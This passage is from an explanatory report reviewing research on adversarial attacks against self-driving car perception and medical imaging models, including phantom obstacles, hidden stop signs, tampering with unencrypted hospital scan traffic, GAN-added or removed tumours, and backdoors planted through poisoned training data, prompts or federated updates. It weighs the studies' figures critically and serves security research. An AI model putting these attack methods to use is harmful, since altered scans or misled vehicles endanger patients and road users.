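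The error also has to be close to the car. A phantom 60 metres away may cause no reaction, while one 5 metres away causes an emergency stop. But close objects are the hardest to falsify, because they cover more pixels and return more laser points. For example, the original FTE attack hid a stop sign from YOLO v5 in every frame beyond 35 metres, but in only 0.3% of frames between 15 and 20 metres.

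Many attacks are dangerous only in certain scenes. A missed stop sign leads to a collision only if someone is crossing, and a car whose map includes the sign may stop anyway. A false forecast causes harm only during a suitable lane change or merge. According to the survey, misread signs, slow detections and wrong forecasts cause harm only in carefully designed scenarios, while a phantom obstacle directly ahead or a real one that goes undetected affects driving more directly.

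Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in the survey, researchers had tested only 4 against a system that combines sensors (sensor fusion). The other 55 results could greatly overstate how well the attacks would work on a car with several kinds of sensor. They are more relevant to cars that rely on cameras alone.

The graphs organise expert judgement and don't give probabilities. Two experts drew each one by hand and settled their differences by discussion. Fifteen specialists then reviewed graphs of papers they had written or knew well. At least 90% found them correct or largely correct, but only 53% were satisfied with how they represent uncertainty. The survey also leaves out end-to-end driving models, which have no separate tracker to correct an error.

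### Tests in which something moves

In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) tested attacks on small research vehicles that follow a track at 1 to 2 metres per second. They repeated each attack ten times, and each run had five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds of attack. The table gives the change in steering, in the vehicle's own units, and the loss of frame rate.

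| Attack | Change in steering | Frame rate lost |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting the steering command | 0.72 | 0.3% |
| Pixel changes calculated in many steps | 0.42 | 68.5% |
| False lane lines from a projector | 0.27 | 4.0% |
| Delaying or dropping camera frames | under 0.1 | about 75% |

Only the projector attack works from outside the vehicle; the others require access to its software. The pixel attack ran on the vehicle's computer and increased processing time by 3,360%, so its effect combines misleading the model with overloading the processor. The projector result is the most relevant to real roads, but the test vehicles had one camera, no sensor fusion and no defences, and the main measure was steering rather than how far a vehicle left its lane.

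Several kinds of test have produced needless braking, including the stereo-camera attack described earlier. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes a phantom vehicle created with mirrors, which the planner treated as a real obstacle. The danger depended on the angle of the mirrors. At 30 degrees, the phantom appeared only when the car was within a few metres and had almost finished its turn, so the car stopped abruptly. At another angle, the phantom appeared earlier and the car braked at the start of the bend.

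In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) tried to stop a simulated car with T-shirts. They hid a stop-sign pattern in a picture of a red camellia and tested it on SimLingo, the only one of 27 driving agents that reliably stopped at stop signs. One pedestrian wearing the pattern made SimLingo report more stop signs than pedestrians, but the car never stopped for them in ten runs. In another test, two pedestrians each wore half of a larger picture. This had no effect when they stood still, but the car stopped in five of ten runs when they walked alongside it.

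The paper presents this as evidence that coordinated patterns turn model errors into system failures. But the car also stopped in three of ten runs when the shirts showed an ordinary camellia, and in one of ten when they were plain. With so few runs, the difference between five stops and three could easily be chance. Movement had a much clearer effect. Across all seven combinations of shirts, the car stopped in 19 of 70 runs when the pair walked with it and in none of 70 when they stood still. Keeping a weak signal in view for longer seems to matter more than optimising the signal.

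### Could better attacks close the gap?

Laboratory figures may exaggerate the danger. The stop-sign studies support this well for older hiding attacks. A 71% miss rate led to no violations in simulation, and most published patterns had no effect on production cars. The lack of tests with sensor fusion is another reason to think so.

Earlier researchers may instead have optimised for the wrong thing, in which case attackers who target the whole system will do much better. The redesigned stop signs support this, since accounting for braking distances was enough to raise the attack's success rate from 0% to as much as 100%. But that was in a simulation where the attacker knew the detector. Wang, Xie and colleagues left the redesigned attack out of the rooftop test because nobody had shown that it transfers to other models, so their 6.67% applies only to attacks designed without considering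 the rest of the car.

Appearing attacks are the best evidence for the second reading. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to make patterns that look like logos or graffiti to people but that models detect as road signs. The patterns succeeded 97% of the time against the sign-recognition systems of two commercial cars. In a separate system-level evaluation, they caused a needless emergency stop every time, while earlier appearing attacks never did. Given how sign memory works, appearing attacks should succeed more often than hiding attacks, but the failure of the earlier ones shows that memory doesn't guarantee success.

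Ningfei Wang and Qi Alfred Chen co-authored the redesigned attack, the rooftop test and the image-generator study. They have published strong evidence for both readings, so they are probably not committed to either. Other groups still need to repeat the work on production cars.

Attackers could also exploit the stages after perception. Zhang, Luo and colleagues list 12 attack combinations that researchers have largely overlooked, and tested three on recorded driving data. In one, they made the detector alternate between labelling a nearby vehicle "car" and "motorcycle". After half a second, the tracker deleted the car's history and started a new track, which was too short for a forecast, so the vehicle's predicted path disappeared. This takes less precision than hiding the vehicle. In another, delaying the LiDAR data by one second made a fusion system miss a vehicle 10 metres ahead. *Cross-Modal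 Phantom* (2026) describes a more direct attack on fusion, which coordinates false camera and LiDAR signals. Tracking and fusion can therefore enlarge an error as well as remove it, though none of this work shows that such attacks would succeed on a moving car.

There is therefore better evidence that attacks can cause needless stops than that they can cause collisions with hidden obstacles. An attack that makes a false object appear only has to work briefly, and the car's memory of past detections and its cautious driving make a stop more likely. Hiding a real obstacle has to work until the car is too close to brake in time.

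An average success rate is also a poor measure of the risk to any one driver. The average in the rooftop test was 6.67%, but two patterns hid the stop sign from C2 every time, and nothing hid it from C1. Cars of the same model usually run similar software, so a pattern that fools one C2 would probably fool most others that pass the same junction.

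## How can a scan be altered to mislead a diagnostic model, and would a clinician notice?

A scan stops changing once the patient leaves the room, so an attacker has to alter it successfully only once, and may have hours to do so before anyone reads it. Hiding an obstacle from a car is difficult because the car keeps moving and its cameras take a new picture many times a second. With a scan, getting access to the file is harder than altering it.

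### Between the scanner and the report

A hospital's scanners send images in the DICOM format to the PACS, whose central server stores them and sends them to radiologists' workstations. An attacker could alter an image on the network, on the server or in the software that displays it. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, 2020) reports that DICOM dates from before cybersecurity was a concern, which left serious security gaps. The paper cites an investigation that found more than 45 million medical images on over 2,000 unprotected servers in 67 countries, where anyone could view them without hacking tools.

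*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) showed that an intruder could both view and alter a hospital's scans. In a covert test at a working hospital, the team connected a device to a CT scanner, then intercepted and altered scans in transit. The hospital had not encrypted this traffic. Its PACS supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, told the team that its customers leave encryption off because "it is not common practice". DICOM also lets a scanner sign each image digitally, which would reveal any later change, but the team had never seen a PACS that used the feature. This was one hospital and one supplier in 2019, so it is weak evidence about hospitals today.

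The effect also depends on which copy the attacker changes. In the English chest X-ray trial, software sent each image to a model in the cloud, while the radiologist read the hospital's own copy. Someone who altered only the cloud copy would mislead the model but not the radiologist. Malware in the viewing software would mislead only the radiologist. In both cases an intact copy exists, and comparing it with the altered one would expose the attack. An attacker who alters the image before it reaches the archive misleads both the model and the radiologist, and this comparison is possible only if the scanner has kept the original.

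### Faint changes and realistic edits

A scan can be altered in two different ways. The first is the usual adversarial example, a faint change to many pixels that exploits the way a particular model works. The tumour is still visible to anyone who looks. The second is to edit the anatomy in the image, by painting healthy tissue over a tumour or adding a tumour that the patient doesn't have. If a tumour has been painted over, a model that finds none has read the image correctly, but the patient still has the tumour. Making the model more resistant to faint changes would not help, because even a perfect reader would be misled by the edited scan.

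Researchers disagree about which method is the bigger threat. Bortsova and colleagues think attackers are more likely to use faint changes, because a small enough change always looks realistic, while a convincing edit takes a lot of data and a generator that is hard to train. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) argue that an expert can easily catch a faint change, because the model's answer won't match what the image plainly shows.

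That second argument assumes that an expert looks at the image, and it works better for false alarms than for missed disease. A radiologist who sees a mark on healthy tissue can dismiss it. But if the model has missed a tumour, there is no mark, and the radiologist has to find the tumour unaided.

### Faint changes by an attacker who has the model

The most quoted figures on faint changes come from Joel, Umrao and colleagues (2021), in *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Stability of Deep Learning Models*. They trained three models to recognise cancer, using 2,600 lung nodules from CT scans, 1,696 breast lesions from mammograms and 4,000 brain lesions from MRI scans. They then ran white-box attacks that changed no pixel by more than ε = 0.004. They had rescaled the pixel values to a standard deviation of 1, so this limit is 0.4% of the normal variation in brightness. Joel, Avesta and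 colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, repeated the experiment and got a slightly different result for MRI.

| Scan | Accuracy without attack (2023) | Accuracy at ε = 0.004 (2021) | Accuracy at ε = 0.004 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 75.4% | 25.6% | 25.6% |
| Mammography | 76.4% | 23.9% | 23.9% |
| MRI | 92.4% | 6.4% | 7.65% |

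In the 2023 results, the accuracies with and without the attack add up to almost exactly 100% in every row. This would happen if the attack reversed nearly all of the model's answers, including the wrong ones. The 25.6% for CT would then mostly be scans that the model had got wrong before the attack. If so, the attack worked almost perfectly on all three models, and the differences between them, including MRI's apparently greater vulnerability, only reflect how accurate each model was before the attack.

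Attacks can also defeat highly accurate models. Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem (2026), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, tested a compact model that finds malaria parasites in blood-cell images with 97.9% accuracy. A white-box attack reduced its accuracy to zero. They also cite a lung CT model whose accuracy fell from 98.91% to 4% under attack.

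### Are medical images easier to attack than photographs?

*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019) argued that medical imaging models are easier to fool than models for ordinary photographs, because much smaller changes were enough to fool them. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) summarises the two reasons the 2019 paper gave. Medical images are full of fine texture, which can make a model's loss very sensitive to small changes. Developers also often adapt large networks designed for photographs to simpler medical tasks, which leaves the networks with far more parameters than they need. Hasan and colleagues mention another explanation from the literature, that medical images are highly standardised and that disease and background look alike.

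Joel and colleagues' 2021 experiment appears to support the claim. At ε = 0.002, accuracy fell by 48 to 62 percentage points on the three kinds of scan, but by only 4.2 points on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and 0.05 points on MNIST (handwritten digits).

This comparison is weaker than it looks, because handwritten digits and pictures 32 pixels wide are poor substitutes for detailed photographs. The CT and mammography models were also wrong about a quarter of the time without any attack, so they probably had low confidence in many of their correct answers, and small changes flip low-confidence answers more easily. Consistent with this, when the team removed the 20% of images that the smallest changes could flip, the models' accuracy without an attack rose by 3.7 to 5.9 percentage points on the remaining images. The images that were easiest to attack were therefore more likely to be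 ones the models already got wrong.

A bigger problem is that these attackers had the model. Bortsova and colleagues studied transfer attacks, in which the attacker has only a substitute for the target model. They used retinal photographs, chest X-rays and microscope images of lymph nodes. The table gives the target's AUC, which is the probability that it scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one. A perfect model scores 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

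| Attacker's substitute model | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same design, same training data | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same design, different data | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Different design, same data | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different design, different data | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Different design, half as much different data | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

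An attacker who knew the target model's design and training data made it perform worse than random guessing. An attacker who knew neither did less damage, and the chest X-ray model's AUC fell by only 0.10. Earlier studies of medical transfer attacks all gave the attacker the target's training data, so they probably exaggerated the risk from outsiders. Even in this experiment, the "different" data came from the same collection as the target's, so an attacker with scans from another hospital would probably do less damage.

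The changes also had to be larger than in a white-box attack. Bortsova and colleagues compared the images side by side and judged that the changes were already faintly visible on chest X-rays. They conclude that medical models may not be very easy to attack without access to them, and that different kinds of image are hard to compare because a change of the same size is easier to see in some than in others.

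One important exception is when both the target and the substitute start from a network already trained on ImageNet, a public collection of photographs, and are then trained further on medical images. Developers often use this kind of pre-training to save time. In this case, the retinal model's AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.00 when the two models shared a design, meaning it ranked practically every diseased eye below every healthy one. It fell to 0.24 when their designs differed. The effect was smaller for chest X-rays, and pre-training usually made the attack less effective for lymph nodes.

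Keeping patient data secret doesn't prevent this. In another test, the team trained the target on a small dataset that the attacker had never seen. When both models were pretrained on ImageNet and had the same architecture, the attack still cut the retinal model's AUC from 0.88 to 0.13. A target trained from scratch on the same dataset was almost unaffected, but its AUC was only 0.61 before the attack, which is too low for clinical use.

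The claim is therefore true in a limited sense. An attacker who has a medical model's parameters can usually fool it with tiny changes to the image. Without them, an attacker's success seems to depend more on how the developer built the model than on whether the image is a medical scan or an ordinary photo.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly tried to make transfer attacks stronger and less visible. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LatAtk*, confine the changes to the lesion, since that is the area that most affects the diagnosis. The altered image is

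x′ = x + M·η

where x is the original, η is the pattern of changes, and M equals 1 inside the lesion and 0 everywhere else. A trained generator produces η. Its training rewards changes that draw the model's attention away from the features it normally relies on, and penalises changes to the visible texture.

The method's success rate averaged 90% on models that grade diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, but only 37% on models that classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. Some other methods were within 1.5 percentage points of it on the skin lesion task.

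These figures probably overstate how well the attack works. All the models were pretrained on ImageNet, which did the most to help attacks transfer between models in Bortsova and colleagues' retinal experiments, and the averages seem to include attacks on the same model that the generator was trained against. The paper also gives the maximum change as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another, so it is hard to say how visible the changes were. The team didn't test CT, MRI or X-rays.

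An attack can be much less effective when the attacker doesn't have the target model. Hasan and colleagues' malaria model had zero accuracy under the white-box attack but 81% under a transfer attack.

*Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (Balli, Stendardo and colleagues, 2026) studied a "model observer", which predicts how confidently a person would spot a faint object in a CT image and where they would place it. Physicists can use such a model to find the lowest radiation dose that still gives usable scans, so an attack on it could affect many patients even though it never processes their scans. The study used images of a plastic test object containing cylinders 3 to 7 millimetres wide.

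Simple white-box attacks altered the confidence rating in up to 75% of cases, using changes that people couldn't see. They altered location less often, in about 25% of cases with small changes and 42% with moderate ones. A slower attack that searches for the smallest effective change succeeded about half the time on both tasks.

Shifting the rating by just one of its four levels counted as a success, so a success could be minor. But if a hospital relied on badly wrong ratings, it might choose a dose too low to show small tumours, or one higher than necessary, for everyone scanned with those settings.

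None of these experiments attacked a commercial diagnostic product. The rooftop test of production cars showed that published transfer rates can be a poor guide to how well attacks work on a product, and there is no obvious reason to expect hospital software to be different.

An attacker may not need a sophisticated method. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, argue that worst-case attacks may be less representative of medical practice than ordinary faults. They measure how often a model stays correct when the image changes at random instead of in the most harmful way. One of their models classified microscope images of bowel tissue with 91% accuracy, but under random motion blur it was right only about 40% of the time. Anyone who can alter an image can blur it without knowing anything about the model. A clinician would notice the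 blur but would probably assume the equipment caused it.

### Adding and removing tumours

Mirsky and colleagues wanted to deceive the radiologist as well as the model. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator makes images and a second network learns to tell them from real ones. Training the two against each other makes the generator's images more convincing. To alter a CT scan, the software cuts a small block out of the lung image, uses the generator to make a replacement that matches the surrounding tissue, and pastes it in. A generator trained on cancers produces a tumour, and one trained on healthy lungs produces normal tissue.

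Three radiologists then read 80 complete lung scans without knowing that any were fake. The team had added cancers to 30 scans and removed them from another 30. The other 20 were genuine, half of them with cancer. The team also gave the same scans to a lung-screening model that had won a major competition.

| Reader | Added cancers reported | Removed cancers missed | Real cancers found | Healthy scans cleared |
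|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist, 2 years' experience | 29 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Radiologist, 5 years | 30 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Radiologist, 7 years | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Screening model | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The paper states that the edits fooled the model completely, but its own results show that the model still detected cancer in 4 of the 30 scans from which tumours had been removed. When the radiologists were asked afterwards, only one had noticed anything odd, some noise near one removed tumour.

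The team then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, five of each kind. They still misdiagnosed 60% of the scans with added cancers and 87% of those with cancers removed. Their accuracy at recognising a removal was 39%, which is worse than chance. The warning helped more with added tumours, partly because one radiologist had noticed a pattern that revealed several of them.

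Less realistic fakes are easier to detect. When the software simply pasted in tumours cut from other scans, the same radiologist identified all ten fakes by their cut edges and mismatched noise. But the radiologist also called three of ten real cancers fake, which in a hospital could be a worse mistake than accepting a fake tumour as real.

Three radiologists is a very small sample. Mirsky and colleagues argue that adding more would probably not change the result because these three agreed so closely, but their agreement doesn't show how other radiologists would do. The test was also artificial, as three-quarters of the scans in the first round were fake. A hospital radiologist can often check the patient's history and earlier scans, and a large tumour that has vanished since last year without treatment should raise questions. That would help much less with a patient's first scan.

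### Can radiologists recognise a fake mammogram?

Zhou and colleagues built a model that classifies mammograms, then used GANs to insert signs of cancer into normal images and remove them from images of cancers. The edits reversed the model's answer in 69.1% of the cases it had originally got right. Removing signs of cancer worked far more often (42 of 44 cases) than adding them (209 of 319). The model was not very good even before the edits, having missed 30 of 74 real cancers.

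Five breast-imaging specialists then looked at 436 mammograms, half of them fake, and judged whether each was real. Next they studied 100 pairs of real and altered images, each pair shown with a picture of the difference, and judged another 440 mammograms.

| Experience | Fakes recognised, before training | Fakes recognised, after | Real images accepted, before training | Real images accepted, after |
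|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

The paper concludes that training shows promise, but only the radiologist with 12 years' experience clearly benefited. The one with 13 years' experience caught more fakes after training, but mainly by becoming more suspicious, and also rejected half of the real images. The least experienced radiologist got worse at recognising fakes. Experience didn't predict who would do well.

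Even at the best of these accuracy rates, routine checks would produce too many false alarms to be useful. If one mammogram in 10,000 were fake, a radiologist who recognised 71% of fakes and accepted 94% of real images would probably catch it, but would also reject about 600 genuine mammograms.

These percentages don't show how many patients would get a wrong diagnosis, because the radiologists were looking for fakes rather than making diagnoses. The CT study is closer to an actual attack, in which nobody has been warned. Zhou and colleagues had to shrink the mammograms to roughly half their original width and height. Two of the radiologists also judged even smaller versions and were generally more accurate with those, so full-resolution fakes might be harder to recognise, if a generator can make them. Both studies used image generators from 2021 or earlier, and newer ones can probably make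 more convincing fakes.

### What happens to the patient

Suppose an attacker removes a tumour from a lung scan, and the patient is sent home with a normal report. In the English trial, lung cancer patients whose report was normal even though the model had marked something typically waited about two months longer for a diagnosis. Those reports were mistakes, but the X-rays were intact, so a doctor who became suspicious could check them again. Checking again would not reveal the removed tumour if the altered scan were the only stored copy.

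The patient's next scan would show the tumour, unless the attacker altered that one too. But the tumour would seem new to doctors who compared that scan with the fake one, and they might think it was growing much faster than it really was.

The radiologists in the CT study agreed that every patient whose scan had an added tumour needed follow-up, and that about a third needed an immediate biopsy or surgery. A new scan or a biopsy would usually reveal that there was no tumour, but by then the patient might have had weeks of fear, an extra dose of radiation and a lung biopsy. Mirsky and colleagues warn that doctors sometimes treat a patient on the evidence of a scan alone, in which case the mistake could lead to an unnecessary operation.

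Hiding a tumour is generally more dangerous than adding one, because further tests can reveal a false positive, whereas a false negative usually ends testing. Judging by the CT study, hiding a tumour is also about as easy as adding one. With cars, by contrast, hiding a real obstacle is much harder than creating a phantom one.

### Advising, sorting and clearing

The harm a faint change can do depends on what the hospital uses the model for. The table shows what would happen if an attacker hid a tumour.

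| What the model does | Faint change that fools only the model | Tumour removed from the stored scan |
|---|---|---|
| Advises a radiologist | The radiologist can still see the tumour | The radiologist reports a normal scan |
| Sorts the worklist | The radiologist sees the tumour later | The radiologist reports a normal scan, later |
| Clears normal scans unread | Nobody looks | Nobody looks |

In the first case, the patient's safety depends on how carefully radiologists look at an image the model has left unmarked. Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, warn that models that don't explain their answers may increase automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much. The Singapore study of AI-drafted reports gives some reason to worry, because radiologists spent only seconds on X-rays the model had classed as normal and seldom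 added a finding of their own.

In the English trial, by contrast, staff often overruled the model, even for some patients who turned out to have lung cancer. Radiologists who ignore the model are harder to mislead through it, but they also miss its correct advice. Neither study involved an attack, but together they suggest that reliance on models varies too much between hospitals for anyone to assume that the radiologist will catch the error.

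Radiologists are even less likely to realise that an attack has happened. The model and the human report often disagreed in the English trial, so one more disagreement would not stand out. Ordinary causes also make models less accurate. Borra and colleagues describe a study of prostate MRI in 13 European centres, in which moving a model to scans from a different manufacturer or protocol lowered its AUC by 0.05 on average. A hospital that noticed its model getting worse would reasonably suspect a new scanner before an attack.

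A model that sorts the worklist can delay a radiologist's seeing an abnormality but can't hide it from them. Delay matters far more for a brain bleed than for lung cancer. The delay might even be longer than if the hospital had no model, because scans the model flags move ahead of those it doesn't.

An attacker can also cause delays by adding false flags. If five scans in a queue of 100 are urgent and the model flags only those five, an urgent scan is third in line on average. If the attacker gets the model to flag 45 others as well, an urgent scan is about 25th on average. Staff would soon notice that many of the flags were wrong, and might start to ignore them all.

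When a model clears scans that no clinician reads, as Vara's software reportedly may in European breast screening, a faint change is enough to hide a cancer from everyone. Screening programmes usually invite women every two or three years, so a woman whose cancer was missed this way might wait that long for another mammogram unless she noticed a lump herself.

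## What can go wrong through the training data?

In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts a model's training data, training process or parameters before a carmaker or hospital installs the model. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish three types of poisoning by their aims. An availability attack makes the model worse at everything, a targeted attack makes it fail on a few chosen cases or one group of patients, and a backdoor makes it fail whenever a chosen trigger, such as a sticker, appears in the input.

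Availability attacks are the easiest to notice because developers measure accuracy before release. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* gives the example of a narrower attack on images of stop signs. If stop signs make up 1% of the test images and the poisoned model misreads half of them, overall accuracy falls by only half a percentage point. A developer could find the problem by measuring accuracy separately for each type of sign. This wouldn't reveal a backdoor, because the test images don't contain the trigger.

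### A backdoor in a chest X-ray model

Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, planted a backdoor in a small model that sorts chest X-rays into "normal" and "pneumonia". The training set had 4,708 images, each only 28 pixels wide. Tamang took 1% of them, about 47 pneumonia images, drew a white square of 3 × 3 pixels near one corner and changed the label to "normal". Training then minimises the sum of two losses:

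Σ L(f(x), y) over the clean images + Σ L(f(x′), t) over the altered images

Here f is the model, x′ is an image with the square, and t is the attacker's label. The model can reduce both parts at once because the clean images don't have the square, so they don't contradict the rule "square means normal". The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Training images altered | Pneumonia images with the square classified as normal | Accuracy on ordinary test images |
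|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 86.6% |
| 1% | 98.9% | 86.9% |
| 5% | 99.9% | 86.2% |
| 10% | 100% | 75.6% |

A hospital that tested the 1% model on its own scans would find it as accurate as an unpoisoned one, no matter how many scans it used. To exploit the backdoor, the attacker still has to get the square onto a patient's scan, unless the trigger is something scans already contain. *BadToken* (2025) used the ordinary "L" marker on chest X-rays to trigger a backdoor in a generative model, with 98% success.

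Tamang also tested ways of finding the altered images, including activation clustering, which uses the model's internal features to split each class into two groups and flags the smaller group if it makes up at most 35% of the class. This method found over 99% of the altered X-rays, with no false alarms on the clean set. But when Tamang altered 10% of the CIFAR-10 photographs, the method found none of them, although the backdoor worked 97% of the time. The 5,000 altered photographs were all added to one class of 5,000, so they made up half of it and exceeded the 35% limit. The method also needs the training images, which a hospital that buys a finished model is unlikely to have.

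### Triggers on the road

A trigger is easier to show to a car, because anyone can put an object beside a road. *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2022) used two traffic cones as the trigger, one upright and one lying down, placed close together in the next lane. The team found no such arrangement in common driving datasets, so it would rarely set off the backdoor by accident. They added the cones to between 20 and 100 of 3,626 training images and changed the labels so that the lane lines went the wrong way. The table shows the average error, in degrees, in the direction of travel implied by each lane detector's output.

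| Lane detector | Unpoisoned, cones in view | Poisoned, no cones | 20 images poisoned, cones in view | 100 images poisoned, cones in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 1.2 | 0.8 | 22.3 | 24.6 |
| LaneATT | 0.9 | 0.6 | 24.6 | 25.4 |
| UltraFast | 0.8 | 0.5 | 15.8 | 20.8 |
| PolyLaneNet | 3.1 | 2.7 | 23.4 | 24.6 |

Twenty images, or 0.6% of the training set, were enough, and using 100 added little. An error of 22 degrees moves a point 10 metres ahead sideways by about 4 metres, roughly the width of a lane.

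Anyone who checked those labels would see they were wrong, so the team also made a version with labels that look right. Software shrinks photographs before training, and common methods use only some of the pixels. The team altered those pixels so that a photograph of a right-hand bend became a left-hand bend with cones when shrunk. The resulting errors were 21 to 35 degrees. Developers could catch this by inspecting the shrunken images, but people usually check the originals.

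In a test with real vehicles, a small unmanned vehicle mistook a right turn for a left turn and hit roadside trees. The evidence from these drives is mainly pictures and videos of individual runs, so it shows that the attack can work but not how often it does.

In *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) used mud spots of any shape, on the road or the lens, to trigger a backdoor in lane detection. These triggers work better as the view changes, but real mud might also set off the backdoor, which could reveal it during testing or cause a crash with no attacker present.

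*MOBA* (Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor in LiDAR detectors triggered by a "Baby on Board" sign that strongly reflects laser light. The researchers poisoned 15% of the training data, changing the labels to shrink or remove the box around any car with the sign. On about 500 recordings with a real sign, they report 90% to 94% success against three LiDAR detectors and 96% against a model that fuses LiDAR with a camera. These figures measure how much the box shrank, not how often the detector missed the car. In a separate test on one detector, 95% of the boxes vanished. Paper signs scored 46% to 51%, which suggests that an innocent driver's sign could partly trigger the backdoor.

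The camera images in the fusion test were intact, but they didn't help because the fusion model had learned from the false labels to disregard them when the sign was present. Fusion is therefore weaker protection against a backdoor than against an attack on one sensor, unless the carmaker trains a separate detector for each sensor.

In *Mirage*, Parsons and Li (2026) consider false labels unrealistic because carmakers either label data in-house under tight control or review the labels they buy. Han and colleagues think a malicious labelling firm could easily poison a dataset. The risk probably varies between companies, but an attack can also work without false labels. Parsons and Li added a cluster of points to cars in 16 of 3,260 LiDAR frames, without changing any labels. When they later added the cluster to pedestrians and cyclists, the detector reported them as cars 73% of the time.

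A detector poisoned with a cluster of random points did so 42% of the time, and with either cluster the detector missed nearly every pedestrian and cyclist. The attack worked poorly unless the cluster started out about two metres across, which would be hard to carry unnoticed. Parsons and Li also tested the attack only on recorded data, so it is far from practical.

Backdoors can affect forecasts as well. A video world model predicts upcoming frames, and some experimental driving systems plan from its predictions. Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026), in *BadDreamer*, poisoned 5% of the training clips by inserting an oncoming delivery rider into the first four frames and leaving the next four unchanged, without the rider. The model learned that such riders disappear. In tests on a public dataset, the rider vanished from the forecast in 92.5% of cases, and in 90.3% the planner drove on when it should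 have slowed. Both happened in 86.2%. If these rates refer to the same clips, the planner also drove on in about 55% of the few cases where the forecast still showed the rider, so the false forecast may not explain every failure.

A backdoor's trigger can be a pattern of movement rather than an object, as in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025), where nearby cars set off the backdoor by driving in a particular way. In *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the poisoned vision-language model scored higher than the clean one on most ordinary measures, so a developer choosing between them by test score would probably pick the poisoned one.

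### Pretrained medical models

Medical developers often start from a foundation model, a large network that someone else has trained on many images and captions. In prompt learning, they leave this network unchanged and train a short list of numbers, the prompt, which the network processes along with the name of each diagnosis. *BAPLe* (2024) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor in the prompt and trigger it with faint noise in the image. In *BAPLe++*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) report that the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time without reducing accuracy on clean images. The attacker could be a company that trains prompts for hospitals, or anyone who uploads a prompt to a public repository.

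The team found that a poisoned prompt can also work on a different foundation model, though this depends on the models and the dataset. Their repair method trains a new prompt on a small set of clean images and pushes it away from the suspect one. It reduced the backdoor's effect more consistently than blurring or compressing the images. But a hospital that has clean, labelled images could instead train its own prompt from scratch.

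Models designed to explain their decisions can have backdoors too. *Birds look like cars* (2025) reports an attack success rate of about 85% against such a model on skin lesion images and bone X-rays.

Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 41 studies and argue in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* that 100 to 500 poisoned samples are enough to compromise a model, whatever the size of its training set. In their hypothetical example, 250 poisoned images in a million make a model miss early lung cancers in certain demographic groups. This example supports their claim poorly, because an attack on a whole group has to outweigh the correct examples from that group, while a backdoor only has to teach the model one artificial pattern. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the number of poisoned samples needed to attack a group is proportional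 to the group's size. A large dataset may therefore protect better against attacks on a patient group than against backdoors.

### Training across hospitals

Privacy rules often prevent hospitals from pooling their scans. In federated learning, each hospital trains a shared model on its own scans and sends only the changes in the parameters to a central server. The server combines them:

new model = old model + Σᵢ pᵢΔᵢ

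Here Δᵢ is hospital i's change and pᵢ is its share of the training data. The server never receives the scans, so it can't check them or their labels. A single hospital can move the average by any amount. Suppose four hospitals have equal shares, and three of them propose changing one parameter by 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. If the fourth sends −23, the average is −5.

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that outliers affect less, such as the median, which is 0.9 for the four numbers. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) tests such rules on medical datasets divided among four or six hospitals or regions. Some rules don't work with so few participants. To tolerate f attackers, Krum needs at least 2f + 3 participants and Bulyan at least 4f + 3, so for a single attacker they need five and seven.

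The amount of data each centre holds also matters. In a dataset of skin lesions, one centre held 53.4% of the training images. If the server weights the median by each centre's share of the data, that centre alone determines the result, even when nobody is attacking. When that centre did attack, rules that depend on these weights lost 16 to 25 percentage points of accuracy to the attack itself. Robust rules that counted every centre equally lost 2 to 4 points to the attack, plus 8 to 10 because the centre's honest data was missing. Robust aggregation can therefore limit the damage from this kind of attack fairly well, but it can't replace the lost data.

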